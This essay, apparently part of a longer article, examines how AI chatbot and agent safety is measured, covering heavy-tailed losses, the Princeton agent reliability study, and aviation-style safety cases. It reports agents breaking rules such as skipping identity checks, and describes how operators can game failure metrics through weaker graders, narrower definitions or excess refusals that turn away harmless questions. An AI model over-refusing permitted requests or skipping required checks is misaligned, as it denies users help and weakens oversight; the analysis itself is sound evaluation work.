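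*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that random tests will often find no failures at all, even if one catastrophic kind accounts for most of the expected loss. The damage from such a failure, C, is no easier to estimate. According to *Dark Speculation*, it is hard even to describe what an AI-assisted biological weapon would look like, let alone how much damage it would do.

### Heavy-tailed losses

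Real losses come in many sizes. They are heavy-tailed if a few enormous ones make up much of the total, as with earthquakes. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If m is $1,000 and α is 1.1, half of all failures cost less than about $1,900, but the mean is αm/(α − 1), or $11,000. The worst 0.1 percent of failures account for 53 percent of the expected loss. An operator who has seen only a hundred failures has probably seen none that bad, so the observed average will usually be well below the true mean. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses does not converge as more failures are recorded.

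Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI losses may be becoming less frequent per use but more severe. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false claims by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the average loss per incident rose more than fivefold over those two years, the average loss per use rose too, despite the lower incident rate.

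Trout and colleagues warn that the usage data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The evidence on severity is even weaker because it consists of a few newsworthy cases. The worst loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Under the Pareto distribution above, four times as many incidents a year would typically make the year's largest loss about 3.5 times as big. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than that, but choosing different cases could have made it look smaller.

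### Harm outside the conversation

The false claims were about Wolf River Electric, and the people who read them may have noticed nothing wrong. In a log, such an exchange looks like a successful search. Other harms can come later, as when a programmer thanks a chatbot for code that works, and somebody exploits a security flaw in it a year later.

If a chatbot gives the same flawed code to 10,000 programmers, one attacker could exploit all of it in a day. A grader would probably miss the flaw or classify each reply as a minor mistake. The expected-loss formula also assumes that each failure causes a separate loss, but here 10,000 small failures combine into one disaster.

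Public incident databases can supply some of the information missing from the logs. However, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes AI harms as systematically underreported and treats the databases' totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, argues in Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. In her example, a gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is safe in an empty desert and very unsafe in a crowded shopping mall, though it is equally reliable in both. Likewise, guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

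A chatbot could cause harm while following its instructions. Suppose its operator tells it to send anyone who mentions suicide to a particular helpline, and the helpline closes at midnight. At 2 a.m., every such reply follows the policy but sends the person to a closed helpline, and the measured failure rate is zero. Conversely, a chatbot that crashes every hour is unreliable but may be safe.

Time to first egregious failure partly avoids this objection because it is based on harmful outputs rather than departures from a specification. But it still defines failure by the output, and harm also depends on where the chatbot is used. The same answer about lethal doses may be fine on a website for pharmacists and harmful coming from a child's toy.

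Leveson also thinks engineers should stop basing their confidence on probabilistic estimates of safety. She has read hundreds of accident reports, and in virtually every case a risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Accident reports leave out the systems that never had an accident, as lists of famous chatbot failures do, so they are limited evidence against such estimates. Her stronger argument is that most probabilistic assessments cover only random hardware failures and treat them as independent, so they leave out software logic, human decisions and parts that work as designed but interact badly.

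### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated safety from reliability when scoring AI agents. The Princeton University team tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into 20 percent of tool calls.

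An agent's overall reliability is the average of three scores: how consistently it behaves, how well it copes with changed conditions, and how accurately it predicts its own success. Its safety score is separate:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

GPT-4o checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. Each counted as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on severity.

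Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because violations are "a *tail phenomenon*". If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent could offset the catastrophes by being consistent. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also said they left safety out because they were still working out how to measure it.

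Accuracy rose steadily across models spanning two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Safety improved more, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67 to 99 percent, but for 10 of the 15 agents, the average severity of a violation was 0.5 or higher. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. The average can still be that high, because if 60 percent of violations count as 0.25 and 40 percent as 1, the average is 0.55.

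The safety score has the same weakness as the averages it was meant to avoid. The agent that causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time would score 0.99, the same as one that makes a minor error in 4 percent of tasks. Severity is capped at 1, so no disaster counts for more than four minor errors. GPT-4o's instructions list exposing personal data as "high" severity, but the formula gives it a weight of only 0.5.

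The test is also small. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, and a violation that happens once in 1,000 runs would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in them. The study is therefore better evidence about frequent mistakes than about catastrophic ones.

### What failure rates are still good for

Failure rates work well for frequent, moderate harms. Suppose an airline's chatbot gets one refund in 200 wrong and cannot refund more than $500. After 100,000 refunds, the airline will have seen about 500 errors, enough to estimate both their rate and their average cost. The $500 limit also rules out rare, very large losses.

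Failure rates may also provide early warning of severe failures. If insults triple after an update, the update may have broken a filter that also blocks weapon recipes, and the operator can discover the fault before anyone asks for a recipe. This works only if mild and severe failures share a cause.

In workplace safety, overall injury rates often seem not to track deaths. Companies have long judged themselves by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data with ten construction companies and found no discernible association between this rate and deaths. (The paper's total of over 3 trillion worker-hours is probably a mistake, since it would require about 88 million full-time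 workers.) Deaths are rare and injury rates fluctuate a lot by chance, so the study could have missed a weak association. Still, preventing cut fingers does not necessarily prevent falls from scaffolding, and in the same way a chatbot that has stopped insulting people may be just as willing to help someone carry out a poisoning.

### What a target would do to the measure

A failure rate becomes less informative once someone's bonus depends on it. Cooper reports in *Safety Metrics* that critics say workplace incident rates are easy to manipulate and distorted by under-reporting. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar warning about their own metrics.

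Suppose a chatbot produces 100 egregious replies in 100 million turns over a 30-day month, and its grader catches them all. The table shows four ways to double the reported time between failures.

| What the operator does | Reported failures | Actual failures | Reported hours between failures | Reported turns between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 7.2 | 1 million |
| Makes the chatbot refuse more | 50 | 50 | 14.4 | 2 million |
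| Narrows the definition of a failure | 50 | 100 | 14.4 | 2 million |
| Uses a grader that misses half | 50 | 100 | 14.4 | 2 million |
| Halves the number of users | 50 | 50 | 14.4 | 1 million |

Narrowing the definition of an egregious failure or looking for failures less carefully does nothing for users. Refusing more requests prevents failures, but it may also turn away a million people with harmless questions, including some who need to know whether they have taken too many painkillers. Halving the number of users also prevents failures, and may be the right decision for a very dangerous model, but it doesn't make the chatbot safer for those who remain.

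An operator can make these tactics visible by publishing the refusal rate, its definition of failure, the grader's estimated miss rate and the number of turns alongside the failure rate. Otherwise, a company that searches thoroughly for failures will appear less reliable than one that does little searching.

### What safety-critical industries add

Aviation regulators sort failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and set stricter limits on how often the more severe ones may happen. A chatbot operator could similarly allow one insult per 100,000 turns but only one response per 100 billion that gives serious help with a mass killing. With separate limits, the operator couldn't offset a rise in weapon recipes by cutting insults. But testing alone could hardly confirm that a chatbot meets the stricter limit, because that would take about 33 years without a failure at 25 million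 turns a day.

Near misses provide more data than failures do. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 weapon recipes that a model writes, the operator has 99 blocked recipes to study for each one that gets out. Some near misses look like successes. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. No harm results because the caller is the real customer, but a thief who guessed a reference could gain access the same way. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends a reporting system for AI agents similar to aviation's, which collects anonymous reports of incidents.

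Engineers also put several barriers between a fault and a disaster. If a model's refusals, a prompt filter and a reply filter each miss one dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, one in a million gets through all three. But if a request that gets past the model's refusals has an even chance of getting past each filter, one in 400 gets through. Measuring how often the barriers fail together is therefore as important as measuring each one.

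A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators formally introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965. A chatbot's developer might claim that the chatbot will not give useful help with nerve agents because of the information the model lacks and the content the filters block, and support each step with test results. A failure rate would be one piece of evidence, and the developer would have to explain why it should hold for future users.

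Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI mostly begin when the model is finished. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because test planes did not crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made.

### What developers report

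Chatbot developers have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tiers describe a model's capabilities and set no maximum probability of harm. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for most of these dangers, but is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation. It also says it grades incidents by severity and investigates their root causes.

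Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI* that the company plans to reduce risk through "layered safety stacks". This describes the design of the barriers but doesn't show how often the layers fail together.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. In its framework, OpenAI promises a similar written justification for accepting a model's risks, which includes foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of Meta, xAI and these three companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.
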